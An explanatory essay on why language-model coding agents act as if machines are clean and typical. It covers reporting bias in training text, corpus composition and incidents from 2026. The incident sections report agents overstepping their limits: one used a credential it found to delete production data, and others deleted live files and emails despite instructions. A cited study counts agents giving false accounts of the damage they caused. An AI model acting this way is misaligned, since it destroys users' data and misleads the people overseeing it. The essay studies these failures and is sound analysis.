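# How training leads language-model agents to expect clean, typical environments

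## What agents assume about a machine before they inspect it

A language-model agent is a language model that issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and then chooses its next step. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor do this on people's own computers, usually with the same file permissions as the person who started them. They often issue commands suited to a newly set-up machine, where the folder is empty, the necessary tool is installed and nobody else is editing the files, without first checking that these conditions hold.

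Three commands are enough to show the habit:

```
mkdir -p archive
cp -r data/* archive/
rm -r data
```

The `mkdir` command makes a folder called `archive`, `cp` copies the contents of `data` into it, and `rm` deletes `data`. For this to be safe, `archive` must not exist yet or must be empty, because `mkdir -p` gives no error if the folder already exists, and `cp` then overwrites any old file that has the same name as a new one. The copy must also succeed, because `rm` runs even if it fails. If the disk fills up halfway through, only half the files are copied but all the originals are deleted. `archive` must be an ordinary folder. If it is a link back to `data`, `cp` refuses to copy each file onto itself, and `rm` then deletes the only copy. Nobody else can be using `data`, because anything a program writes there between the copy and the deletion is lost. There must also be no hidden files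 in `data`, because by default an asterisk does not match names that begin with a dot, so a settings file such as `.env` is deleted without being copied.

An agent could check most of these conditions by listing both folders first. Each condition is likely to hold, so the agent may be tempted to skip the listing, but the risks add up. If each of the five held independently on 95% of working machines, all five would hold on about 77%.

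The environment state is everything that is true of the machine or service an agent acts on, including its files, software, settings, permissions, running processes, and other users. A default-state assumption is a belief about that state that the agent acts on without checking. "Belief" is shorthand here. Whether or not language models have beliefs, we can observe that an agent issued a command that is safe in one state and harmful in another, and that none of its earlier steps had established which state it was in.

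A prior is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible states before it observes anything in the case at hand. The prior alone doesn't determine whether the model checks. A model might assign a 30% chance to `archive` already existing and still not look, if nothing in its training made looking worth the extra step, while another might assign a 1% chance and look out of habit. A skipped check is therefore weak evidence about the prior, so the cause of the behaviour is harder to establish than the behaviour itself.

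A clean start is a starting state with no leftovers from earlier work. Clutter is what ordinary use leaves on a machine without causing a visible error, such as old build folders, stale settings and uncommitted edits (changes not yet recorded in version control). The definition excludes problems like a missing program because they produce an error message, which the agent reads at its next step and can act on. An `archive` folder full of last year's files produces no such message.

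The three commands follow what database theory calls the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be present as absent. A traveller can read a railway timetable this way because it lists every train, so if it shows none at three in the morning, there is none. An agent starting a task has its instructions, perhaps a listing of the project folder, and little else, with no assurance that these cover everything on the machine. Treating the rest as absent is sound on a machine just built from a complete written specification, but it regularly fails on a laptop with four years of work on it.

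An agent that strictly treated everything unlisted as an open question would never finish looking. Engineers also make assumptions about default states all day. The risk of an assumption depends on how often it is false where the agent works and how much damage follows when it is. Agents also make default assumptions that the closed-world assumption doesn't cover. They assume that Python is on the machine, which is an assumption of presence, and that a folder is an ordinary folder, which is an assumption of typicality.

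### How a model comes to act on a machine

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus of web pages, books and code. It runs no commands at this stage, so it learns about computers only from what people have written about them. People do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen, a mismatch known as reporting bias.

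Post-training follows pretraining and usually begins with fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of good work. For an agent, these examples can be whole trajectories, which are full records of a run, including its reasoning, actions and observations. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome (by running software tests, for example), and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the model learns from the results of its own commands.

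Trial and error on this scale requires many machines where mistakes do no lasting harm. Developers commonly use containers. A container is an isolated software environment that its operator creates from a fixed image, a stored copy of files and programs, and deletes after use. Every attempt at a task can therefore start from the same clean state.

The harness is the program that supplies a model's tools, prompt and execution environment. In training, the harness sends the model's commands to a container. When a customer installs the product, the harness may send the same model's commands to the customer's own computer.

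### Two incidents in 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, recounts that the agent was working in staging, a copy of the service where developers test changes before release, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It sent a single delete request using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume, which held the production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped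 to staging only" and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the request went to a production volume and adds that Railway has since recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. He does not confirm that staging and production shared the volume, so that detail rests on the agent's word. It is at least plausible, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one particular environment, and the delete operation applies to the volume and all its data.

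The evidence for the September incident is thinner. It comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and one early news report, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, used the word "allegedly" in its headline. According to a later and fuller account, TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer had asked Claude Code for a series of repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to a folder elsewhere on the computer. These led to the live files. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, adds that the agent had written its own Python script to clear out the old copy, and had meant the script not to follow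 symbolic links, the more familiar kind of pointer from one place in a file system to another. A junction is a different kind of object, and the script followed the junctions into the live files. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live, and it also destroyed most of the project's stored history. The agent had allowed for links but assumed that they would all be of the usual kind.

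The September case is therefore the more instructive of the two. If an agent never thought about links, a reminder in its instructions might fix that. The September script already included a precaution, but one suited to the typical machine.

The PocketOS agent's statement about itself is not evidence of what caused the deletion. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, makes a weaker version of this point, cautioning that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation that produced the command. In this case the conversation may well have supplied the answer. The agent's statement opens by quoting, in capitals, an order never to guess, apparently one of the rules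 it was working under, and then describes the deletion as a guess. With that rule in its context and the owner demanding to know what had happened, a model would be likely to write about guessing whatever the cause had been. The agent may never have considered the question of sharing, or it may have considered it and rated the risk as small, and the delete request would have been identical either way. Outsiders can check the command, the state of the machine when the command ran, and any reasoning the agent wrote down before it acted.

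### The scale of the problem

Two incidents are little evidence of how common such incidents are. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026 and across 13 harnesses. Most (205) were issues users filed on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack the agent, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's requests in 105. These counts overlap because a bad command usually does damage only if the harness or the user lets it through.

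Of the 168 reports in which the model was at fault, 130 involve an action that did not match what the user wanted. Zhong and colleagues divide these into wrong goals, wrong scope and incorrect use of tools. They have no category for false assumptions about the machine, so the number of such cases is unknown. Some reports clearly describe a different kind of error. An agent that deletes files when its user asked it to archive them has got the task wrong, whatever it assumed about the disk. Other reports come close to describing a false assumption about the machine. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which the shell reads as the user's home directory unless the command marks it as a plain name. The agent's command did not mark it, so it deleted the home directory instead. The stray file was clutter, and the command would have been correct for almost any other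 file name.

The reports also cannot show how often agents act on a false default. People write to GitHub about damage they have noticed, and nobody counted the runs that ended well or those in which an agent overwrote an old build folder that no one missed. The 168 model failures are only those that someone found worth reporting. Measuring the rate requires controlled experiments.

In the same reports, where the agent's reaction to the harm is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Immediately after erasing a file, one agent declared that no problems had occurred. These reactions may depend partly on what the agent can see. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the change. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive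 side effects, agents detected and undid the damage. The test concerns the state after a command, not before it, but it suggests that agents will use such information when they receive it right after acting.

An agent that succeeds in a tidy test can also fail on a real machine for reasons that involve no assumption about the machine. TechRadar reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a small toy inbox, where it behaved as intended. When she then gave it her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, although she told it to stop. A larger inbox makes for a longer session, and in long sessions the harness may condense the earlier conversation and lose the user's instructions. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 28 of their reports, and Yue wrote on X that the size of her real inbox had caused it in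 her case, losing her original instruction.

There are three possible explanations for why agents expect a clean, typical machine. One is that people who write about computers leave out ordinary clutter, so a model trained to predict their writing learns to expect tidier machines than the ones people use. Another is that reinforcement learning takes place largely in newly created containers, where the usual defaults hold and an agent loses nothing by not checking them. The third is that the failure happens during the run itself, when the agent has already seen a file listing or warning that contradicts its assumption but doesn't use it.

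## The case for written text: what people leave out

People who write about computers leave most of the machine out, as people do with any familiar subject. The usual explanation comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative activity in which each speaker contributes what the shared purpose requires. He thought speakers follow two maxims of quantity, which are to give as much information as the exchange needs and to give no more than that. Similarly, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

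Grice doubted whether the second maxim was needed, since saying too much might only waste time and his maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he also saw that unnecessary information can mislead, because hearers look for the speaker's reason for giving it. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and the answer is that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Bank employees rarely go to prison, so the remark suggests that this friend might. Similarly, if instructions for copying files say that `archive` is not a link back to the original folder, readers will wonder whether such a link has caused problems before.

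Writers leave out whatever they expect readers to take for granted about a machine's state, and on a developer's laptop that may well be a folder full of old builds. These omissions therefore make text favour clean machines only if people also describe clean machines more readily than cluttered ones.

### How often people write about things, and how often they happen

Omissions in text were an early problem for researchers trying to collect general knowledge from it. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), questioned the assumption that things people mention often are also common in the world. They used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text gathered around 2006, in which "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is fifteen times as frequent as "was on time". Phrases such as "her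 eyes" and "my eye" occur 18 million times and the same phrases with "spleen" 47,000 times, although almost everyone has eyes and a spleen.

Nobody has counted how often most of the events in these comparisons really happen, so Gordon and Van Durme rely on the reader's knowledge that, for example, people breathe more often than they murder. Travel accidents are an exception. In the United States in 2006, cars crashed about 4.3 million times, motorcycles about 101,000 times and aeroplanes 83 times. The web text mentions car crashes 1.7 million times, motorcycle crashes 269,000 times and plane crashes 604,000 times. That is 0.4 mentions for each car crash, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough because the text covers other countries and years, but no plausible correction would close the gap between planes and cars, which is a factor of about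 18,000.

Gordon and Van Durme offer several hypotheses about what people leave out. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence, so they mention blue pencils but not yellow ones. They also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. They do report unsurprising things they care about, and what they leave out varies with the kind of writing.

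An old build folder on a working laptop is expected and trivial, so its owner has little reason to mention it. A broken installation, however, stops the owner's work and may send them to a help forum.

### From machines to text

The effect on a body of text follows from simple arithmetic. The number of texts that describe a given state of a machine depends on how many machines are in that state and on how likely their users are to write about it:

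share of texts describing state *s* = P(*s*) × w(*s*) ÷ the sum of P × w over all states

Here P(*s*) is the share of machines in state *s*, and w(*s*) is the chance that somebody writes about such a machine in a way that reveals its state. If people write about the same event many times, as they do with plane crashes, w is the average number of write-ups and can exceed one.

The numbers in the following example are invented. They describe 100,000 machines.

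| State | Share of machines | Chance of a write-up | Machines | Texts | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 2% | 45,000 | 900 | 75% |
| Cluttered | 50% | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 | 4% |
| Broken | 5% | 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 21% |

Half of the machines are cluttered, but only one text in 24 describes a cluttered machine. Broken machines appear about four times as often in the text as in the world, because people write about unusual events more than routine ones. Taken alone, that would make a model trained on the text overestimate how often machines are faulty, putting the rate at one in five.

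An agent starting a task, however, usually has an instruction and no error message, so the texts that most resemble its situation are those that report no fault. Of these 950 texts, 900 (about 95%) describe clean machines, but only 47% of the 95,000 machines without a fault are clean. On this account, an error message should change the agent's expectations a great deal, because its situation then resembles a different group of texts. Clutter produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to change its expectations.

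The 95% depends on two ratios. There are 0.9 clean machines for every cluttered one, and a clean machine is 20 times as likely to get a write-up, which makes 18 texts about clean machines for every text about a cluttered one. If a clean machine were only five times as likely to get a write-up, 82% of the fault-free texts would describe clean machines. If the chances were equal, the share would be 47%, the same as among the machines. The explanation from text therefore works only if clean machines are in fact much more likely to get a write-up, which could be so if people who write instructions mostly start from a clean machine.

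The formula also leaves out people who write about their work on cluttered machines without mentioning the clutter. There are presumably many of them. A model can't distinguish their texts from those written on clean machines unless the clutter changes a command's result. Counting these texts would make written text look even cleaner.

More text of the same kind does not help, because the proportions stay the same. A corpus ten times as large would have 9,000 texts about clean machines and 500 about cluttered ones. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story from Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense. In Lenat's story, Cyc inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that time was. Adding more biographies of famous people from that time would have strengthened the conclusion.

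A reader who knew how likely each kind of machine was to be written up could recover the true numbers. Dividing 900 texts by 2% gives 45,000 clean machines, and dividing 50 texts by 0.1% gives 50,000 cluttered ones. People make a rough correction of this sort when they read a newspaper, so they don't conclude from the news that planes crash more often than cars. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text as it is, biases included, so it isn't obvious that a model would learn to make the same correction.

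### Whether language models inherit the bias

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated the 2013 comparisons with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave the models incomplete sentences such as "The person is" and recorded how strongly each model favoured various verbs. They then compared the results with estimates, based on American statistics, of how often people do or experience these things in a lifetime. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. Simple counts of phrases in web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77.

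The models were thus less accurate than the counts. They did better on some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but worse on thinking and breathing, and they rated dying as even more frequent than it is in the text. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores are not really estimates of frequency, though researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

The errors also varied with each model's training data. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated the frequency of newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. If the same holds for text about computers, a model's expectations will depend on the mix of manuals, tutorials and complaints in its training data.

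Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they took the right answers from Wikipedia sentences, which have the same bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by asking crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. The researchers sorted the objects into three groups: those with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach; those with a few, such as apples; and those that can be almost any colour, such as shirts and cars.

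People name the colour of a carrot less often than the colour of a shirt, as we would expect if they leave out what readers can assume. In a large collection of digitised books, a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for objects with one typical colour, 9.7% for those with a few, and 20.3% for those that can be any colour. The order was the same in Wikipedia, at 1.5%, 1.9% and 3.0%. When writers do name the colour of an object with one typical colour, it is often because the colour is unusual. In the books, for example, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

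Paik and colleagues then asked models to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The answers matched what people write more closely than what people see. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, they correlated with the phrase counts at about 63 and with the human ratings at only 40 to 43. The models did worst on objects with one typical colour, where the text is least informative.

CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, did better. The researchers trained a small additional network on 311 of the objects to read colours out of each model, then tested it on objects it had not seen. CLIP's correlation with human judgments was 64, against 55 for the best text-only model. A photograph of a banana records its colour whether or not anyone thinks to mention it. The nearest equivalent for a computer is a full listing of the files on a machine that somebody actually uses.

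A similar bias may affect people who have to rely on what others say. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the poor colour information in sighted people's language. If so, the problem lies at least partly in the text, and a better learner with only the same text might still make the same mistakes.

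### What larger models change

The models in these early experiments were small by later standards. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the colour task to three families of models, T5, GPT-3 and PaLM. The largest, a version of PaLM, had 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest model that Paik and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues gave each model a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities it gave to eleven colour words. In some runs, they put one or five completed examples before the sentence.

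Choosing the colour that occurs most often with each object in the book collection gives the right answer for 36.3% of objects. The small models from the earlier work scored between 31.8% and 37.6%, little or no better than counting. PaLM reached 64.9% with five examples, and the largest GPT-3 reached 63.1%. On objects with one typical colour, where the bias should be worst, both scored above 80%, while counting scored 43.9%.

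As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the correlation between its answers and the phrase counts fell slightly, from 62 to 60, while its correlation with human judgments rose from 53 to 66. A model that only memorised which words occur together would probably follow the counts more closely as it grew.

Liu and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for this. Their counts cover phrases of two or three words. Longer passages might state an object's usual colour outright, and a large model may remember more of them. It may also have learned that "most" calls for the typical colour, while unusual colours tend to appear in sentences without such a word. The researchers also warn against generalising from colours to other kinds of visual knowledge.

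Without examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM scored much lower, at 42.6%, only six points above the counts. The model was the same in both conditions, so it already had the knowledge, but the question alone did not bring much of it out.

Colour is also a fairly simple case, because a carrot has one usual colour. To study judgments of how likely events are, Kauf and colleagues tested five models on pairs of sentences, one plausible and one not. They marked a model correct if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. In 128 pairs, the implausible event was usually impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher." In another 129, it was usually just unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny," which was paired with "The nanny tutored the boy."

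The models chose correctly in 93% to 98% of the pairs with impossible events, but in only 74% to 84% of those with unlikely ones. People scored 100% on the impossible events and 95% on the unlikely ones. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did not close the gap. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, since people write about unlikely events out of proportion to how often they happen, and hardly ever about impossible ones. Grammar may explain part of the gap too. A model can learn that "bought" requires a living buyer from how people use the verb, even if it has learned nothing about teachers or laptops.

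An empty folder and a full one are both possible, so an agent's assumptions about a machine are judgments of likelihood, like those in the sentences about nannies and boys. The models' scores also depended heavily on wording. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words of a sentence with near-synonyms, human plausibility ratings for the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. A model could therefore rate a cluttered machine as likely under one description and unlikely under another.

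Work from 2026 suggests that scale has not solved the problem. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, compared how people and language models infer from a remark whether an event is typical. In most experimental settings, the models lacked the common-sense knowledge to judge how typical an event is in general, so they struggled to follow cues that guided people. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies models that combine images and text, and examines whether people who describe images need specific instructions to include what they would normally omit. It treats the older text-only problem as one that researchers overcame by adding large collections of common-sense facts, but the results of Chi and colleagues suggest that this view is optimistic.

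### From bananas to build folders

The colour results are a serious objection to the explanation from text. If a large model can learn that bananas are yellow from books that mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, it might also learn that laptops are cluttered from text that seldom mentions clutter.

Text does contain indirect evidence of this kind. Gordon and Van Durme point out that sentences often reveal what their writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, many software projects include a `.gitignore` file, which lists files that version control should ignore, commonly build folders, logs and files left behind by editors. A model could learn from these lists that such leftovers are common, even though the people who wrote them were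 not trying to describe a messy machine.

Early models used such clues poorly. Shwartz and Choi asked five models which of two outcomes was more plausible, and tried adding sentences like "but it didn't break" to the comparison. Accuracy fell for four of the five, apparently because the models were insensitive to negation. Larger models may well do better, given their results on colours.

One reply to the objection is that somebody states the colour of a banana, while almost nobody writes down the clutter on a particular machine. That is true, and no increase in scale will recover a fact that is absent from the text. But this reply is limited, because even with a perfectly unbiased corpus, an agent would have to look to find out whether one user's `archive` folder has files in it. An agent could learn from a corpus how often such folders already exist, which is a general fact like the colour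 of bananas, and people do sometimes complain in writing about the state of their computers. If asked, a current model would probably describe most developers' laptops as untidy.

But nobody asks an agent that question before it writes a command. Liu and colleagues' prompt asked directly about most objects of a kind, and PaLM still needed examples to do well. An agent has a task and perhaps a short listing of files, and it produces the command that tends to come next in such a context. If most similar passages in its training text involve an empty folder, or a full one whose contents nobody mentions, then `mkdir -p archive` followed by `cp` is a natural continuation, even for a model that would describe laptops as untidy if asked. Scale therefore weakens the claim that models don't know about clutter, but does much less to weaken the claim that they fail to use this knowledge when they write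 commands.

The experiments from 2020 to 2022 tested expectations about colours and everyday events, not files or installed software, so applying their results to computers is an inference. They also tested models on single sentences. Kauf and colleagues excluded models with further training after pretraining, whereas present-day agents have had a good deal of it. Tests with altered defaults could bring the evidence closer to what agents do. The size of the effect depends on how much more often people describe clean machines than cluttered ones, and the worked example used a made-up ratio of 20.

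## What tutorials, documentation and help forums say about the starting state

Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio. A rougher check is to look at the main kinds of writing about computers and see what sort of machine each writer assumed.

### Instructions that begin on a new machine

Installation guides are mostly written for readers who are starting from nothing. For example, NGSI-LD Tutorials' *Installing the Docker Engine on Ubuntu* covers installing the container software Docker "for the first time on a new host machine". This is sensible because used machines differ in many ways, and a new machine is the only starting state a writer can expect strangers to share.

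READMEs, the files that introduce a software project, usually tell the reader to download the code, install the libraries it needs with a command such as `pip install -r requirements.txt`, and run the program. The `pip` command only adds libraries on a new machine, but if several projects share one set of Python libraries, it may replace a version that another project needs. The damage may not show until somebody next runs that project.

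With a Dockerfile, the clean start is guaranteed. A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for building a container image, and it normally opens by naming an existing image to start from:

```
FROM ubuntu:24.04
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git
RUN mkdir /work
```

Every build starts from the chosen Ubuntu image, so the writer can know that `/work` does not exist yet. The `-y` flag answers yes in advance to the installer's questions, which may include whether to remove packages that conflict with the new one. Removing them does no harm in a fresh image, but someone who runs the same line on a laptop agrees to removals they might have refused.

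Automated-test configuration files list the commands a service should run whenever somebody changes a project's code. On GitHub, most of these jobs run on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that GitHub hosts. For the smallest jobs, GitHub creates a container at the start and removes it at the end, according to its *Supported runners and hardware resources*. GitHub installs a range of tools on these machines in advance and updates them weekly. The writer of such a file can therefore assume, as agents tend to, that there are no leftovers from earlier jobs and that the usual programs are present. Projects can also run jobs on their own machines, where leftovers may survive from one job to the next.

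Source code makes up far more of the training data than any of this, and it too reaches the model in a clean state. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the training data of StarCoder2, a family of openly documented models for writing code. For each project on GitHub, they took the latest committed version of the main branch and removed files that a program had generated. A commit cannot contain uncommitted edits, and it normally leaves out whatever the project's `.gitignore` file excludes, such as build folders and logs, though some projects commit their build folders by mistake. The resulting snapshot shows the project roughly as it would look on a computer that had just downloaded it. Such snapshots supplied 775 billion of the 913 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) in the largest model's data.

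### Where documentation mentions the exceptions

Manual pages give more balanced coverage of possible starting states. According to GNU's *mkdir*, the command reports an error if the name already exists, unless the user gives the `-p` option and the name belongs to a directory. Arch Linux's *MKDIR(1)* summarizes `-p` as "no error if existing". Training on either page exposes a model to the case where the directory already exists.

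Both pages give the rule for each case but not how common each case is, which is appropriate for a manual. Neither covers the harm done when a script then uses `cp` and mixes new files with old ones, because that harm comes from combining two commands and each has its own page. A model would have to put the two pages together, and it would still need some idea of how often the folder already exists to judge whether to check.

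By the same rule, plain `mkdir` also checks whether the folder already exists. If the agent in the `archive` example had written `mkdir archive && cp -r data/* archive/`, where `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds, an existing folder would have caused an error before anything was copied. People add `-p` so that a script can run twice without failing.

Prerequisite and clean-up sections do the most to correct this omission, because they can account for software already on the reader's machine. Docker's guide for Ubuntu lists the supported Ubuntu versions, then asks readers to uninstall any conflicting packages, since their Linux distribution may have supplied unofficial ones. The NGSI-LD tutorial asks readers to check their versions of Docker and a companion tool, and to upgrade if necessary.

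Such sections cover only leftovers that would interfere with the installation, and the remedy is often to return the machine to a clean state. A tutorial on Ubuntu's discussion forum has readers remove the old Docker packages and then run `sudo rm -rf /var/lib/docker`, with a note that this deletes all images, containers and volumes. Docker users commonly use volumes for data that must outlast a container, such as a database. The command is correct for someone who wants a fresh start, but a model trained on many passages like this one could learn both that an earlier installation may exist and that the routine response is to delete it. A passage that has the reader check a version number is less likely to teach a model that deletion is routine.

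### Forums, where the fault comes first

The strongest objection is that people often write about machines in a bad state. Help forums and issue trackers, where users report faults to a project's developers, contain little else. The training data for StarCoder2 includes 11.1 billion tokens of GitHub issues and 10.3 billion from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, compared with 1.6 billion of documentation that the researchers collected from websites and package managers. A model trained on so much text about faults should have learned not to assume that a computer is working properly.

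Forum users state the fault first. Lozhkov and colleagues kept this order when they prepared the text, placing an issue's title before its comments and a question before its answers. When the model predicts a helper's reply, such as a request for a folder's contents or a suggestion to clear a stale cache, the complaint is already in its context. What it learns from forums may therefore not carry over to a routine request, which contains no complaint.

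That is an inference from how the text is arranged, not an experimental result. Researchers could test it by checking whether agents inspect a machine more carefully after a user has complained about it, even when the complaint is unrelated to the folder the agent is about to change.

Forum etiquette also leads people to remove irrelevant details from their questions. Stanford's *Getting help*, a guide for people learning to program, asks anyone with a question to prepare a reproducible example by first including everything someone else would need to run the code, then removing whatever the problem does not depend on. If they do this well, the question contains a few lines of code that fail on any computer and no details about the one where the problem first occurred.

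Many people don't write good minimal examples. In *the minimal reprex paradox* (2017), a software developer estimates having reminded users to post one probably 500 times, and expects to do so perhaps 5,000 more times. Issue trackers therefore still contain untidy reports, along with pasted logs and file listings that incidentally show the state of a real machine. These are probably the best evidence of ordinary clutter in a text corpus.

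Researchers remove some of that evidence when they clean the data. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the middle out of comments longer than 100 lines and dropped Stack Overflow questions that had fewer than three answers. Pasted logs and listings often run past 100 lines, and a question about the peculiar state of one person's computer is unlikely to attract three answers. Both filters may remove traces of clutter more often than other text, although nobody has reported measuring this.

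Forum threads sometimes describe clutter, such as an old build folder or a forgotten setting that turned out to have caused a fault. A model can learn from these threads that such things exist and do harm, but the clutter they describe had already produced a symptom. Upgrade guides are another exception because they start from an existing installation, though the writer usually knows its version.

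People write about used machines when use has caused a fault or when the leftovers are the subject. They seem rarely to describe a routine job on an untidy machine and mention the untidiness before it has caused a problem, although that is when an agent most needs to check the machine before acting.

### How much of each kind models read

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports the mix of topics and formats in 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages, sorted by small classifiers trained on labels from a large language model. It also measures how the mix changes when developers keep only the pages that a quality filter rates highly. It tests two filters: FineWeb-Edu, which favours pages with educational value, and DCLM-fasttext, which favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

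| Format | All pages | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

These shares cover every subject. The tutorials include cooking recipes, and most of the comments presumably have nothing to do with computers. Pages about using or developing software make up about 5% of the text. If tutorials were as common among those pages as elsewhere, software tutorials would be about 0.2% of the text, or 360 million tokens. This estimate is rough because some formats are more common in certain topics, as Wettig and colleagues found for documentation and software development.

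The filters substantially change the ratio of tutorial text to text from question-and-answer forums. Before filtering, there are 4.5 tutorial tokens for every forum token. FineWeb-Edu raises this to 5.6 and DCLM-fasttext lowers it to 2.0. Two developers could start from the same web pages and, by using different filters, train on data where one ratio is nearly three times the other. If written text shapes what agents assume about a machine, the choice of filter might matter.

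Code-focused data has a different mix. The figure of 1.6 billion tokens for documentation in the StarCoder2 data excludes documentation inside the projects themselves, which is mostly in Markdown, the format of most READMEs. Lozhkov and colleagues kept 244 gigabytes of Markdown because they expected it to contain documentation. That is more than they kept of any programming language, and about 13% of the total for the 32 popular languages they list. At four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, it comes to about 60 billion tokens, nearly three times the issues and Stack Overflow combined. Not all of it is instructions, and much of it is not in English. The data also includes 1.9 million Dockerfiles, but they are short and total only 1.2 gigabytes.

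These figures do not separate text about clean machines from text about cluttered ones, so they do not give the missing ratio. They also come from research corpora, which may differ considerably from the training data of the leading commercial agents. The companies behind those agents do not publish the composition of that data.

Lozhkov and colleagues added information about the starting state to some of the Kaggle notebooks in the StarCoder2 data. Kaggle is a data analysis site where people publish their code in notebooks, and a quarter of the notebooks in the sample load a table of data from a file. A reader who sees only the code cannot tell what was in that file. The researchers downloaded the data for 8.6% of the notebooks and placed a summary of its columns and missing values before the code, along with four sample rows. Scripts on GitHub have no such record of the folders they ran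 in.

### What READMEs leave out

Studies of READMEs mostly record which sections they contain. *An Empirical Study on README contents for JavaScript Packages* (2018) identified 22 themes that each appear in more than 1% of packages. Usage, installation and licence were among the common ones. For *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (2022), researchers labelled about 5,000 READMEs that accompany AI research papers. Installation instructions appeared in 61.9% of them, and the researchers judged 5.8% too thin for anyone to run the code.

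The installation instructions in a README may be wrong. *Open Source Software Development Tool Installation* (2024) describes a survey by Aghajani and colleagues in which 65% of 146 software professionals named faulty tutorials as a problem they commonly encounter. It also describes a study by Mirhosseini and Parnin of whether readers can carry out the steps in software tutorials. The obstacles included missing instructions and links to resources that were no longer available.

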